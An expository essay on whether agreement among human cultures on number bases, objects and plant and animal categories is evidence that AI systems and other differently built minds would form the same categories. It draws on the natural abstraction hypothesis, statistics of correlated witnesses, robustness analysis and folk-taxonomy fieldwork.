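# Does human agreement on categories show that differently built minds would agree too?

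## What is being inferred from human agreement, and why might it fail?

People who have never met and speak unrelated languages often divide the world into similar categories. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) take this agreement as evidence that the categories exist in the world itself, and that any capable learner, including a machine, would arrive at them too. But all people have nearly the same senses, bodies and needs, and share an evolutionary history, so their agreement may reflect these similarities more than the structure of the world.

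Counting shows how this can happen. The linguist Comrie's *Numeral Bases*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, sorts 196 languages by the base of their number words, the number that speakers multiply to build larger ones. In Mandarin, for example, 26 is "two-ten-six". The base is ten in 125 languages and twenty in another 20, and 22 more use twenty up to 99 and then count in hundreds. So 167 of the 196, about 85 per cent, build their numbers on ten, twenty or both.

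Arithmetic doesn't favour base ten, since sums come out the same in base eight or twelve, and some languages use those bases. Base ten more likely comes from the hand. Comrie, in *Typology of Numeral Systems*, proposes that lower bases usually come from the body: ten from the fingers, twenty from the fingers and toes, eight from the spaces between the fingers, and twelve from the finger joints without the thumbs. Number words often support this hypothesis. In Hixkaryana, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, the word for five means "half of our hands" and the word for ten means "our hands completely". Some counting systems that don't use base ten also follow the body. Kobon speakers in Papua New Guinea count from the left little finger up the arm, reach the shoulder at 10 and the hollow above the breastbone at 12, and continue down the other side to 23.

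Base ten has also spread through contact between languages. Mesoamerican languages counted largely in twenties before the Spanish conquest, and Comrie describes how many of them then borrowed the Spanish word for a hundred, and often most of the higher numbers too. The 125 decimal languages in the survey therefore did not all arrive at base ten independently. It would be wrong to infer from the survey that ten has a special place in nature, and a counting creature with eight fingers would be unlikely to count in tens.

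Solid objects seem to be a different case. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a water bottle. It contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), yet six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, because the particles move together. They do so whether or not the observer has fingers, so a robot with wheels and a camera would need far less computation to predict where the bottle would be next if it treated the bottle as one thing.

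A *category* is a group of things or situations that a learner treats as alike in order to predict, act or communicate. A *learner* is anything that forms categories from data, together with its sensors, body, objective, architecture and prior assumptions. A *differently built mind* is a learner whose sensors, body, objective, architecture or training data differ from those of humans. A difference in prior assumptions alone doesn't count. The *world explanation* is that people agree because the world has structure that any competent learner would find. The *shared-learner explanation* is that they agree because they have the same build.

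The world explanation seems right for solid objects, and the shared-learner explanation seems right for base ten. For most categories it is much harder to tell which is right, because everyone anthropologists have interviewed lived in the same physical world and also had a human body. Shared biology is therefore a *confound*, a factor that varies with the supposed cause, or stays fixed alongside it, so that we cannot separate their effects using the data.

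### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known version of the world explanation in AI safety is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which he introduced as a research project in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction here is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what matters for predicting other things. Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, "abstractability", is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. The second, "human-compatibility", is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, "convergence", is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same abstractions.

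His standard example is a gas, which he pictures as balls bouncing without friction in a box. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay constant. Information about everything else is lost, because chaos magnifies the smallest uncertainty about positions and speeds until an observer knows nothing useful about them. Only the conserved quantities help predict the state of the box much later. Similarly, a gear has a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a more general result, the "telephone theorem". When things interact directly only with their neighbours, the only information that still matters at a great distance is information that is passed along almost perfectly.

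Wentworth proposes a different test for each claim. For abstractability, one would simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional. For human-compatibility, one would check whether a person would recognise the resulting summaries. For convergence, one would train various artificial learners in an environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside them.

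A survey of human cultures bears directly only on human-compatibility, and it supplies only half of that comparison, a list of the categories people use. The other half, an independent list of the summaries that physics makes available, has to come from another source. Surveying more people cannot test convergence, because convergence is a claim about minds that are not human.

Still, Wentworth uses some human evidence. In the AXRP interview, he observes that people seem to converge on similar abstractions, and he emphasizes how quickly babies learn words. He reasons that an image of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ forms. A concept such as "apple" gives a yes or a no for each form, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of them, so finding the right concept by elimination would take about 2ⁿ examples. Wentworth puts *n* at roughly a million, yet babies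 need only one or two examples.

The calculation shows that children have strong expectations about what a word could mean, but not where those expectations come from. They may track summaries available in the world to every learner, as Wentworth thinks. Or they may come from how humans are built, in which case two children would guess the same meaning because they are built alike, while a machine might guess something else. Adults could talk to one another perfectly well under either explanation.

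### From human agreement to other minds

Written out in full, the inference looks like this:

1. Groups of people with little or no contact form many of the same categories.
2. The best explanation of their agreement is structure in the world.
3. Other capable learners, AI systems among them, meet the same world.
4. So those learners will form the same categories.

Fieldwork can test the first premise. Contact between groups can inflate agreement, as it did with Spanish numerals, but researchers can look for isolated groups. Other learners do exist in the same world, but it is doubtful that they all meet the same parts of it, because each learner meets only what its sensors pick up.

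Shared biology makes it harder to infer structure in the world from human agreement. The inference treats that structure as the best explanation of the agreement, but a rival explanation predicts the same observation. If people agree because they are built alike, unrelated groups will agree too. Adding cultures to the survey doesn't help much, since speakers of a 197th language would also have ten fingers. How much the agreement should still raise anyone's confidence depends on how probable it would be under each explanation.

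Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave an early statement of the worry in two blog posts in 2008. In one, he argued that people are necessarily very alike. Complex biological machinery needs many genes that work together, and evolution has to assemble it gene by gene. If gene B is useful only in bodies that already carry gene A, selection does little to spread B until A is common. If an adaptation needs six genes and a tenth of the population carries each, only one person in a million has all six, so selection has almost no effect on the full set. By the time a complex organ or mental faculty exists, practically everybody has it. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for differences between the sexes. The remaining differences between people are small variations on a common design, which is why a newly contacted people turns out to tell stories, make promises and smile.

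One reader objected that B can spread even when only a fifth of the population carries A. Selection for B is then five times weaker, but it may still be strong enough. The confound doesn't require people to be strictly uniform, though, only to resemble one another far more than they resemble a machine.

The companion post placed this small human cluster inside the space of all possible minds. A trillion bits could specify two to the trillionth power minds, so a claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky advised resisting generalisations about all possible minds. He was especially suspicious of the usual method, imagining oneself in the machine's place and reporting what one would do.

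The large number of possible minds does not show that capable minds differ. Presumably most programs in the space of possible minds predict and achieve nothing, whereas Wentworth's hypothesis is about learners that cope with the world. If coping requires certain categories, capable minds could be alike however large the space is. Yudkowsky's argument still holds as a point about sampling. Humans come from one small part of the space, so their agreement cannot show how alike capable minds are elsewhere in it.

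*Abstractions are not Natural*, a more recent blog post, goes further and attributes nearly all convergence to similarities in the learners' sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals. Its clearest example is an imaginary game on a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels. The player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel underneath it. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. Both systems see the whole grid and have to keep their programs short. The post predicts that the first system will end up with the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second with "rim" and "middle", though nobody reports having run the game.

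A hundred isolated systems that all play for halves would agree with one another completely, and a researcher who knew no other players might conclude that the grid itself is divided into halves. A reader of the post fairly replied that if both kinds of player shared a board, each would need the other's categories to predict what the other will do. They would then converge in a sense, but the halves and the rim would be worth learning because another player cares about them.

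### Is pressure natural for every observer?

The gas is Wentworth's best case, so it is a good test of how much depends on the observer. The researcher Martín Soto questioned the example in a written exchange with him. Soto suggested that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, and asked whether it would be useful to a mind that cared only about the exact position of one particle.

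Wentworth answered that it would. Pressure, volume and temperature summarise almost everything that the earlier state of a gas reveals about its later state, which includes the particle's position, so the summary is still useful for the odd goal. He allowed one exception, where a mind cares about something it cannot predict at all, such as a digit many decimal places into the particle's position, and so has no use for any summary.

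Soto objected that a mind whose goal concerns the position of one chosen particle in a gas seems to have no reason to track pressure. The gas can be in a huge number of microscopic states. Grouping these states by pressure is nearly independent of grouping them by the particle's position, so knowing the pressure gives almost no information about where the particle is.

Wentworth replied that an observer can't freely choose what to track. Its observations determine which states it can tell apart, and all real observations have limited precision. Because the system is chaotic, an observer without extraordinarily precise measurements of the earlier state can't predict the particle's later position any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. The observer can discard even more information, but it can't get a better summary.

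Soto then drew the consequence: if the summary depends on what an observer can detect, an observer with different sensors might have different natural abstractions. Wentworth agreed. It is an important concession. (*An Ontology of Representations* argues that even the gas variables rest on an observer's choices about how to group microscopic states.)

His defence of convergence rests on capability instead. Sometimes the details of a goal become clear only late, as in a board game whose players learn the winning condition near the end. Until then it helps to gather resources, information and all-purpose tools, and a mind that is good at this will track many abstractions and pick up others when it needs them. Its sensors matter less because it can build instruments, just as people who cannot see infrared can make a thermal camera. Soto found this plausible and expected the starting point to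 matter little in the end, though he wanted quantitative arguments for it. Another reader doubted that the gas was a fair model because it has one obvious level of summary. Most real situations have many, the reader argued, and a mind with limited resources will learn only the few that serve its goals.

Even if Wentworth is right about highly capable minds, that gives little support to the inference from human agreement. Cross-cultural studies of everyday categories mostly concern what people notice with unaided eyes and hands, and by his own account the observer's sensors make the most difference there.

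### One set of abstractions or several?

The claim that minds will converge is also ambiguous. John Maxwell, a commentator on Wentworth's work, proposed separating two versions. In the *unique* version, there is one definitive set of natural abstractions, and humans and AI systems will both arrive at it. In the *useful* version, only a limited number of abstractions work well for prediction, and ours are among them, so an AI system that learns widely has a good chance of learning ours too.

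Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, raised whales as a case of people getting a category wrong, since older texts call them fish. Wentworth disagreed that anyone had missed a natural boundary. Grouping whales with fish still helps with questions about body shape, but grouping them with mammals helps far more with questions about metabolism or genes, and so with most of what biologists study. Both groupings are good, and the choice between them depends on what someone wants to know.

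If the unique version is true, there is only one good set of categories to find, and that could be enough to explain why humans agree. The confound is then a rival explanation, since people may have merely inherited the same habit instead of finding those categories. Disagreement between cultures would also be hard to explain under the unique version. Polynesian navigators, for example, worked with concepts that modern sailors find hard to follow.

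The useful version easily accounts for the navigators, because different tools and purposes can lead people to different items in the stock. But it makes agreement harder to explain by the world alone. If several groupings would serve, and unrelated peoples keep settling on the same one, something else must explain the choice, and an obvious candidate is that people have similar bodies. For example, eight, ten, twelve, twenty and sixty all work as number bases, but having ten fingers favours ten. So even someone who accepts the useful version should expect a differently built mind to choose differently some of the time.

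Wentworth's reply to *Abstractions are not Natural* comes close to granting this. He says each environment has a specific and discrete set of natural abstractions, and highly capable agents can use nearly all of it. Narrower or weaker agents use only part of the set, and those with similar sensors and goals tend to use similar parts. He says it would count against his view if capable, general-purpose agents with different goals and constraints failed to converge. If he is right, humans could agree because their shared biology leads them to use the same part of the set their environment makes available. A survey of humans would then show only which abstractions humans use, and not the rest of the set.

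*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the concepts we should expect other minds to share with us depend on what else they have in common with us. It compares learning with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved much the same body shape under the same laws of hydrodynamics, but that shape also depended on having a spine. Squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like them. By the same reasoning, aliens subject to our physics should have concepts of arithmetic, geometry, causes and rough physical objects. If they also lived at our scale and acted in similar surroundings, they should have concepts of liquids, containers, paths and tools. They would have concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

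A reader who favours the natural abstraction hypothesis objected that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal. The reader conceded that if learners must share much more than these pressures before they agree, the hypothesis loses the strength that made it worth caring about.

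## How much does agreement count when all the witnesses are built alike?

If each culture is a witness to how the world divides, Comrie's survey of number words seems to supply almost two hundred witnesses. If two hundred people separately saw an accident and described it the same way, their agreement would settle what happened. If they had all watched the same faulty recording, their agreement would be worth little more than one person's account, even if they had never spoken to one another. Unrelated cultures have separate histories, but their shared biology could act like the recording.

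### How many independent witnesses?

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose that *n* witnesses make errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if one witness's error is no guide to another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. Together the witnesses are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on voting among AI models, credits the formula to Kish, who published it in 1965.

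Each witness's error has a part that all the witnesses share and a part that is private. Averaging reduces the private part but not the shared part. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the error variance of the average of *n* witnesses as σ²(r + (1 − r)/n), where σ² is the variance of one witness's error and *r* is the fraction of that variance due to the shared part. As *n* grows, this falls towards rσ². The average of *m* independent witnesses would have an error variance of σ²/m, so setting the two expressions equal shows that *n* witnesses are equivalent to m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

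With a correlation of 0.5, 100 cultures count as 100/50.5, or about 2, independent witnesses. The first ten already count as 1.8, so the other ninety add less than a fifth of a witness. However many cultures there are, the total can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.1. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) came to the same general conclusion about information used in decisions, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

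*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors of 15 language models on rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty answers carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied around their average with almost no correlation, as independent answers should. But the averages were wrong, and different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Isolated cultures could be similar. Their isolation would make their departures from the human norm independent, but the norm could still be peculiar to humans.

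The correlation in the formula is between witnesses' errors, so it can't be worked out from how often they agree. Two perfectly accurate witnesses always agree, and neither makes any errors. To measure *r*, a researcher needs to know the right answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies AI models as judges, counts a verdict as an error when it differs from a trusted label. There are no trusted labels for the correct way to divide up plants or colours, and whether a correct way exists is part of the dispute. So the value of 0.5 for cultures is only an illustration. The formula shows how much a bias shared by people would weaken the evidence from their agreement, but not whether they have such a bias.

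It also assumes that every pair of witnesses is equally correlated, but cultures come in clusters. *Hidden Clones* points out that a large family of models with nearly identical errors is worth about one vote, although it casts many. The Mesoamerican languages that borrowed the Spanish word for a hundred were a cluster of this kind. Counting each cluster once removes the correlation due to contact and common descent, but not any due to human biology.

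### Agreement that fits two explanations

A third possibility, besides the world and shared-learner explanations, is *arbitrary convention*, meaning that each culture arrived at its categories by historical accident, with no guidance from the world or from human biology. To calculate what agreement can and can't establish, suppose a researcher starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third.

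The researcher then finds that unrelated cultures agree. If categories were arbitrary conventions, this would be very surprising, because there are many arbitrary ways to divide things and separate cultures would rarely arrive at the same one by accident. The researcher therefore gives agreement a probability of, say, 0.01 under that explanation. Agreement is expected under each of the other two explanations, so it gets 0.9 under both. To update, the researcher multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of agreement under it, then rescales the three results so that they add up to 1.

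Next, suppose a differently built learner forms the same category. Say the probability of this is 0.01 if people agree by convention, 0.2 if they agree only because of how they are built, and 0.8 if the category comes from the world. All these numbers are illustrative.

| | Arbitrary convention | Shared learner | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Cultures agree | 0.006 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
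| Cultures agree, and so does a differently built learner | 0.0001 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Cultures agree, but a differently built learner does not | 0.011 | 0.791 | 0.198 |

Agreement among cultures nearly rules out convention but leaves the other two explanations equally probable. Agreement from another hundred cultures wouldn't change that, as long as both explanations predict it equally well. The single machine's agreement favors one of them because it is four times as probable under that explanation as under the other.

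How strongly the machine's agreement favors one explanation over the other depends on the 0.2 chance that it would agree even if the category came from human biology. If that chance were 0.6, perhaps because the machine had learned from human writing, its agreement would raise the probability of the world explanation only to about 0.57.

Human agreement still raises the probability of the world explanation from a third to a half. Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* proves that when new evidence eliminates a rival hypothesis, the favoured hypothesis gains more the more plausible the rival was and the better the rival fitted the earlier evidence. So a cross-cultural survey that finds agreement should impress someone who took seriously the idea that categories are arbitrary conventions. Someone who had always dismissed that idea, and was wondering only whether categories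 come from the world or from human biology, would learn almost nothing from it.

### What a survey of humans cannot separate

The calculation treats the explanations as exclusive, but the world and the learner could both contribute to a category. As a causal graph, this has one node for the world, one for the learner, and one for the categories of each culture. An arrow runs from the world to every culture's categories, and another runs to them from the learner. (Evolution would add an arrow from the world to the learner.)

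Both are then what the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called a common cause. According to his principle, published in 1956, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that explains the correlation. The common cause "screens off" each event from the other, meaning that once we know whether it occurred, one event gives no further information about the other.

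The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady often eat together. The food is bad one night in ten. Each actor has a 0.8 chance of falling ill after bad food and a 0.1 chance otherwise, so each is ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9 per cent of nights (0.17 × 0.17). In fact, both are ill on 7.3 per cent. The correlation disappears if we look only at nights with bad food, or only at nights with good food.

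However, if there are two common causes, holding one constant leaves the correlation that the other produces. If the actors also slept in the same damp lodgings, they would still tend to fall ill together on nights when the food was fine.

The principle concerns correlations, so applying it to categories requires something that varies. For many pairs of plants, one could record whether each of two isolated cultures puts both plants in the same category. If the cultures' answers are correlated, there must be a common cause.

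A learner's build determines which features of the world affect its categories, so a correlation between different cultures' categories can depend on human biology even though that biology is the same in every culture. If people sort plants by colour, the correlation comes from real differences between the plants, but it depends on colour only because of how human eyes work. We could attribute the correlation to the world alone if the effects of biology and the world simply added up, because biology would then contribute only a constant.

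The simplest model with such an interaction makes this precise. Let *W* be some feature of the world, *L* some feature of the learner, and *C* how sharply the learner separates two kinds of thing:

C = a + bW + cL + dWL

Here *b* is the part of the world's effect that is the same for every learner, and *d* measures how much the effect depends on the learner. Among humans *L* has a fixed value, *h*, and the equation becomes

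C = (a + ch) + (b + dh)W

Fieldwork in different habitats varies *W*, so it can reveal the two sums in brackets, but not the separate terms in either one. A large *b + dh* might mean that the feature matters to every learner, or only to learners like us.

Suppose two kinds of fruit differ in colour in one valley but not in the next. People score 9 out of 10 for how sharply they separate the two kinds in the first valley, and 2 in the second. A robot with a colour camera also scores 9 and 2. Another robot, whose camera registers only brightness, scores 2 in both valleys because the two kinds of fruit are equally bright. The colour difference therefore adds 7 points for people and the first robot, and none for the second robot. Nobody could have worked out either robot's scores from the human scores.

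Comparing different learners in one environment shows how the learner affects the categories formed there. The imaginary pixel game is an example, because its two systems see the same grid but score points differently. Studying one kind of learner in several environments, as cross-cultural fieldwork can, shows how the environment affects that learner's categories. Finding out whether the environment's effect depends on the kind of learner requires at least two of each, with a result for every combination. It also helps if the learners differ in only one respect, as in experiments that vary a machine's architecture, objective or training data separately. Otherwise, anything that differs between the learners could explain why their categories differ.

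### Does independence have to be complete?

Philosophers of science know this problem from the study of *robustness*. A result is robust if several different methods all detect it, and scientists often take this as a sign that the result is real. Wimsatt (1981) points out in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that if each of *m* methods has a probability *p* of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead us is *p* to the power *m*. Three independent methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail one time in a thousand.

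Wimsatt uses robustness to explain why seventeenth-century philosophers thought that shapes were in objects and colours were in us. We can detect a shape by sight and by touch, but a colour only by sight. A table's edges look and feel as if they are in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. This agreement between the senses is a reason to trust the world explanation for solid objects, and it doesn't depend on surveying cultures. Touch gives a person a partly independent check on sight, which a second person's eyes don't provide because they use the same method as the first person's.

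The arithmetic fails if the methods share a source of error. Wimsatt's example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others. Different biologists had built twelve mathematical models with mostly different assumptions, and nearly all the models implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles and found that group selection could overpower selection between individuals. He examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that each counted against group selection. Every model contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained all five. Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection. Wimsatt blames their shared habits of thought, such as treating a group as a mere collection of individuals.

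Full independence may be too much to ask, though. The biologist Richard Levins recommended testing a result with several models that share a core biological assumption but simplify the rest in different ways. He called the truth that emerges "the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that models with a common core are not independent. If the core produces the result in one model, it will probably do so in the others.

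Schupbach agrees that such models are dependent, but denies that this makes them useless. Brownian motion illustrates the point. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that the cause was the unusual shape of that species' pollen. Pollen from other plants also moved, which ruled this out. A vital force in living matter was still a possible cause until Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. Further experiments changed the container, the liquid and the lighting. Decades later, physicists concluded that the liquid's molecules caused the motion.

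These experiments were far from independent, since most of them differed in only one detail. If the way Brown suspended the particles had misled him in one experiment, it probably would have misled him in the others too. The experiments were valuable because each could eliminate a rival explanation that earlier ones hadn't ruled out. In Schupbach's terms, a new method is diverse in the right way if the favoured hypothesis would strongly explain why the method detects the result, and a surviving rival would strongly explain a failure to detect it.

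By this criterion, the first few cultures in a survey can be very useful. An isolated culture can rule out contact as the explanation for a shared category, and a culture from a different habitat can rule out a feature of the local landscape. But no human culture can rule out human biology. Testing another one for that purpose is like testing another kind of pollen to find out whether Brownian motion depends on living matter.

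Even the right kind of method may share many things with the earlier ones. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) use graphs that resemble causal diagrams to show when this sharing matters. Ideally, the only path between two pieces of evidence runs through the hypothesis. If both also depend on some doubtful assumption, a second path connects them, and they may agree because the assumption is false. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, biologists using several preparation techniques and both light and electron microscopes reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists later concluded that the preparation had created it. But two methods can safely share an assumption that is practically certain, such as a well-established theory of optics.

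People share a biology, and it may affect the categories they agree on. A new witness therefore has to differ from us in the parts of that biology that might affect the category in question. A machine with light sensors unlike ours could be a good witness about colour even if it ran on Earth, among the same objects as we do, but a machine with a copy of the human eye would be a poor one, however different the rest of its body.

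Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, distinguishes raising confidence from reaching high confidence, a distinction that fits both the formula and the Bayesian example. Margherita Harris had argued that the independence these arguments assume is not credible. Lehtinen grants the criticism but holds that a further method can raise confidence without independence, while high confidence overall requires showing that every false assumption is independent. Likewise, at a correlation of 0.5, a second witness adds a third as much as an independent one would, but no number of such witnesses is worth three independent ones.

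### Why disagreement counts for more

Disagreement among cultures would be stronger evidence against the world explanation than agreement is for it. In the Bayesian example, agreement raised the probability of the world explanation from 0.33 to 0.50, roughly doubling its odds. Disagreement would have had a probability of 0.99 under convention and 0.1 under each of the other explanations, so it would have cut the probability of the world explanation to 0.08, dividing its odds by more than five.

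Humans are an easy test for strong convergence, the claim that practically all capable learners form the same categories. Such similar learners would probably agree even if the claim were false, so their agreement does little to support it. But if learners with the same senses, bodies and brains form different categories, there is little reason to expect a machine with none of these to match any of them. Disagreement counts equally against the shared-learner explanation, so it doesn't help to choose between the two. It is also weaker evidence against the useful version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows different learners to choose different categories.

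Defenders of convergence can reply that cultures differ in what they need and what they have seen. People who have never seen snow have no use for a category of snow, but they would soon recognise it as a distinct kind of thing if they moved somewhere snowy. They would have lacked the category because they had no data on snow, which hardly shows that the grouping is arbitrary.

The reply is a good one where it applies, and it makes disagreement count less against the world explanation. If different needs and data mean that cultures have only a 0.6 chance of agreeing under both the world and the shared-learner explanations, disagreement leaves the world explanation with a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.08. Researchers can also test the reply by checking whether people pick up a category once they have the relevant experience, or by comparing two peoples who live in the same forest and depend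 on the same plants. If those two peoples still divide the plants differently, needs and data are a much less convincing explanation.

But the reply makes the world explanation a weaker guide to machines. A machine's needs and data can differ from ours far more than those of any two cultures differ from each other. If such differences explain why cultures disagree, the chance that a differently built learner would agree with us should also be lower than 0.8.

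## Do people everywhere sort plants and animals the same way?

Plants and animals are useful for studying agreement between cultures because most communities live among hundreds of kinds and name many of them. Biologists have also classified the same organisms by anatomy, breeding and ancestry, so a fieldworker can compare a community's names with the biologists' species as well as with another community's names. But biologists are human too, so a match with their species doesn't show that a differently built mind would sort organisms the same way.

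Anthropologists call a community's everyday classification of plants and animals a *folk taxonomy*. The best-known claim that folk taxonomies are alike comes from the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven, who studied the Tzeltal Maya of highland Chiapas, Mexico. They had earlier drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from largely the same data.

### From plant to coast live oak

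In 1973 the team proposed that all languages group living things into a few ranks, each inside the one above. In *Linguistic Ethnobiology*, Hunn and Brown (2011) illustrate the lower ranks with California's oaks, and the example extends easily to the top rank.

| Rank | Example | What is typical of the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Unique beginner | plant | Covers the whole domain, and often has no name |
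| Life form | tree | Five to ten in a language, each covering many kinds |
| Generic | oak | The most numerous rank, often with several hundred members |
| Specific | live oak | Fewer than the generics, usually in small sets |
| Varietal | coast live oak | Rare, and mostly for prized crops |

The *folk generic* is the central rank. Children learn the names of generics first, and people usually recognise a generic by its whole appearance rather than by a list of features. Most generics belong to a life form, but some stand alone. English speakers don't usually think of a cactus as either a tree or a bush, and many Mexican Indians treat maize as its own category rather than as a kind of grass.

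The form of a name is the main clue to its rank. A generic usually has a name of its own, such as "oak", while a specific adds a word to the generic's name, as in "white oak" and "black oak". This clue can mislead. Poison oak, for example, is not an oak, so a fieldworker also has to find out what a name contrasts with.

Generics made up about three-fifths of the categories in each of three counts from Mexico. *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom* (Hunn 1975) reports 342 generics among 563 Tzeltal animal categories. *Mixtepec Zapotec Ethnobiological Classification*, also by Hunn, reports 520 generics among 868 plant categories and 256 among 443 animal categories for the Zapotec of San Juan Mixtepec. Hunn led all three counts and worked with Berlin's ranks, so they are not three independent tests of the scheme.

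### Same plants, opposite conclusions

Boster's *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology* describes how the team changed its mind. In 1966 it compared Tzeltal plant names with botanical species. It used categories with no named subdivisions and called them folk specifics, though that term later took on the narrower meaning in the table. Of 200 such categories, 34 per cent matched exactly one species, 41 per cent lumped several species together, and 25 per cent covered only part of one. The team concluded that folk categories bore no predictable relation to species. Its explanation was that people split the plants they grow and use, and lump those they have little use for.

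The 1973 scheme changed which folk categories are compared with scientific species. Suppose a language has names for sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn, and none of the three has named subdivisions. Under the 1966 rule, each counts as a unit, and because each covers only part of the species *Zea mays*, there are three mismatches. Under the 1973 scheme, the three are specifics within the generic "corn". Only the generic is compared with the species, so there is one match and no mismatch.

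A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the 1966 sample, 68 categories matched a species, 82 lumped several together, and 50 covered only part of one. If those 50 came in pairs, with each pair dividing one species, replacing each pair with the generic above it would give 25 new matches. If nothing else changed, the share of categories that match would rise from 34 per cent to 53 per cent (93 of 175), even though the plants and people's knowledge of them would be the same.

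There was a reason to change the unit, since the old one counted "sweet corn" the same way as "banana", though only the banana is a separate kind with its own name. But the new unit doesn't always improve the match. Hunn lists five Tzeltal names containing *toht*, "robin", such as "yellow robin", "thorn robin" and "black robin", each for a different species of thrush. Under the 1966 unit, these would count as five matches, but under the 1973 unit, "robin" counts as one generic that lumps five species.

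More worryingly, researchers may need biology to identify the generics in the first place. Hunn (1976), in *Toward a Perceptual Model of Folk Biological Classification*, complained that identifying them took an "artful weighting" of linguistic, formal and biological considerations. If biology helps decide which categories count as generic, some of the match between generics and species is built in. Researchers can't always identify generics by their names alone. By the naming rules, "dog" should be a life form like "bird", because it includes hounds, setters and terriers, which have names of their own. The Tzeltal name for one live oak looks like the name of a generic, but most people Berlin's team asked classed the tree as a specific kind of oak.

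The rank of a species can also depend on how people live. Brown compared plant names in 16 languages of farming peoples and 20 of peoples who didn't farm. Two-word names like "white oak" made up 35 per cent of the names in the farmers' languages and only 3.6 per cent in the non-farmers'. English speakers, for example, call three fish king, silver and dog salmon, while Indians of the Columbia River give each a separate generic name. Both recognise the same three species but name them at different ranks. So the evidence that people agree on which kinds exist is better than the evidence that they agree on ranks.

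### How closely do the names match species?

The most impressive figures are for birds. The zoologist Ernst Mayr recalled that the New Guinea villagers he lived with in the late 1920s had 136 names for the 137 species he could tell apart. In 1966 Jared Diamond reported that 85 per cent of 110 bird names used by the Fore, also of New Guinea, exactly matched a local species.

Names for other organisms match scientific species less well. In Berlin's later count, 61 per cent of Tzeltal plant generics corresponded to a single species. For Tzeltal animals, Hunn's figure was only 44 per cent, but it rose to 92 per cent when he measured the match in another way. Invertebrates lowered the first figure because many Tzeltal names for them cover a whole genus, family or order, and that measure counted only matches to a single species.

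A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose an order of insects has two families and seven species. The first family contains genus P (species 1, 2 and 3) and genus Q (species 4 and 5). The second contains only genus R (species 6 and 7). A community has four names for these insects:

| Folk category | Species covered | Exactly one species? | Exactly one scientific group? |
|---|---|---|---|
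| A | 1, 2, 3 | No | Yes, genus P |
| B | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 5, 6 | No | No |
| D | 7 | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four categories match if only single species count, and three match if a scientific group at any level counts. Category C doesn't match under either rule, because the smallest scientific group that contains both species 5 and species 6 is the whole order, which includes five other species.

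Hunn's measure of dissimilarity makes the second kind of comparison. It scores each folk category by how far it falls short of matching a scientific group at any level, then combines these scores into one index. The index is 0 if every folk category matches some scientific group perfectly, and 1 if the two systems differ as much as possible. In the example, A, B and D match perfectly, so only C would raise the index.

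The score for Tzeltal mammals was 0.07, and a preliminary figure for birds was lower. Most of the named kinds within the Tzeltal category of small rodents correspond to a scientific genus, as category A does. But the category as a whole also includes shrews, which look like mice but are not rodents, so, like category C, it does not match a scientific group.

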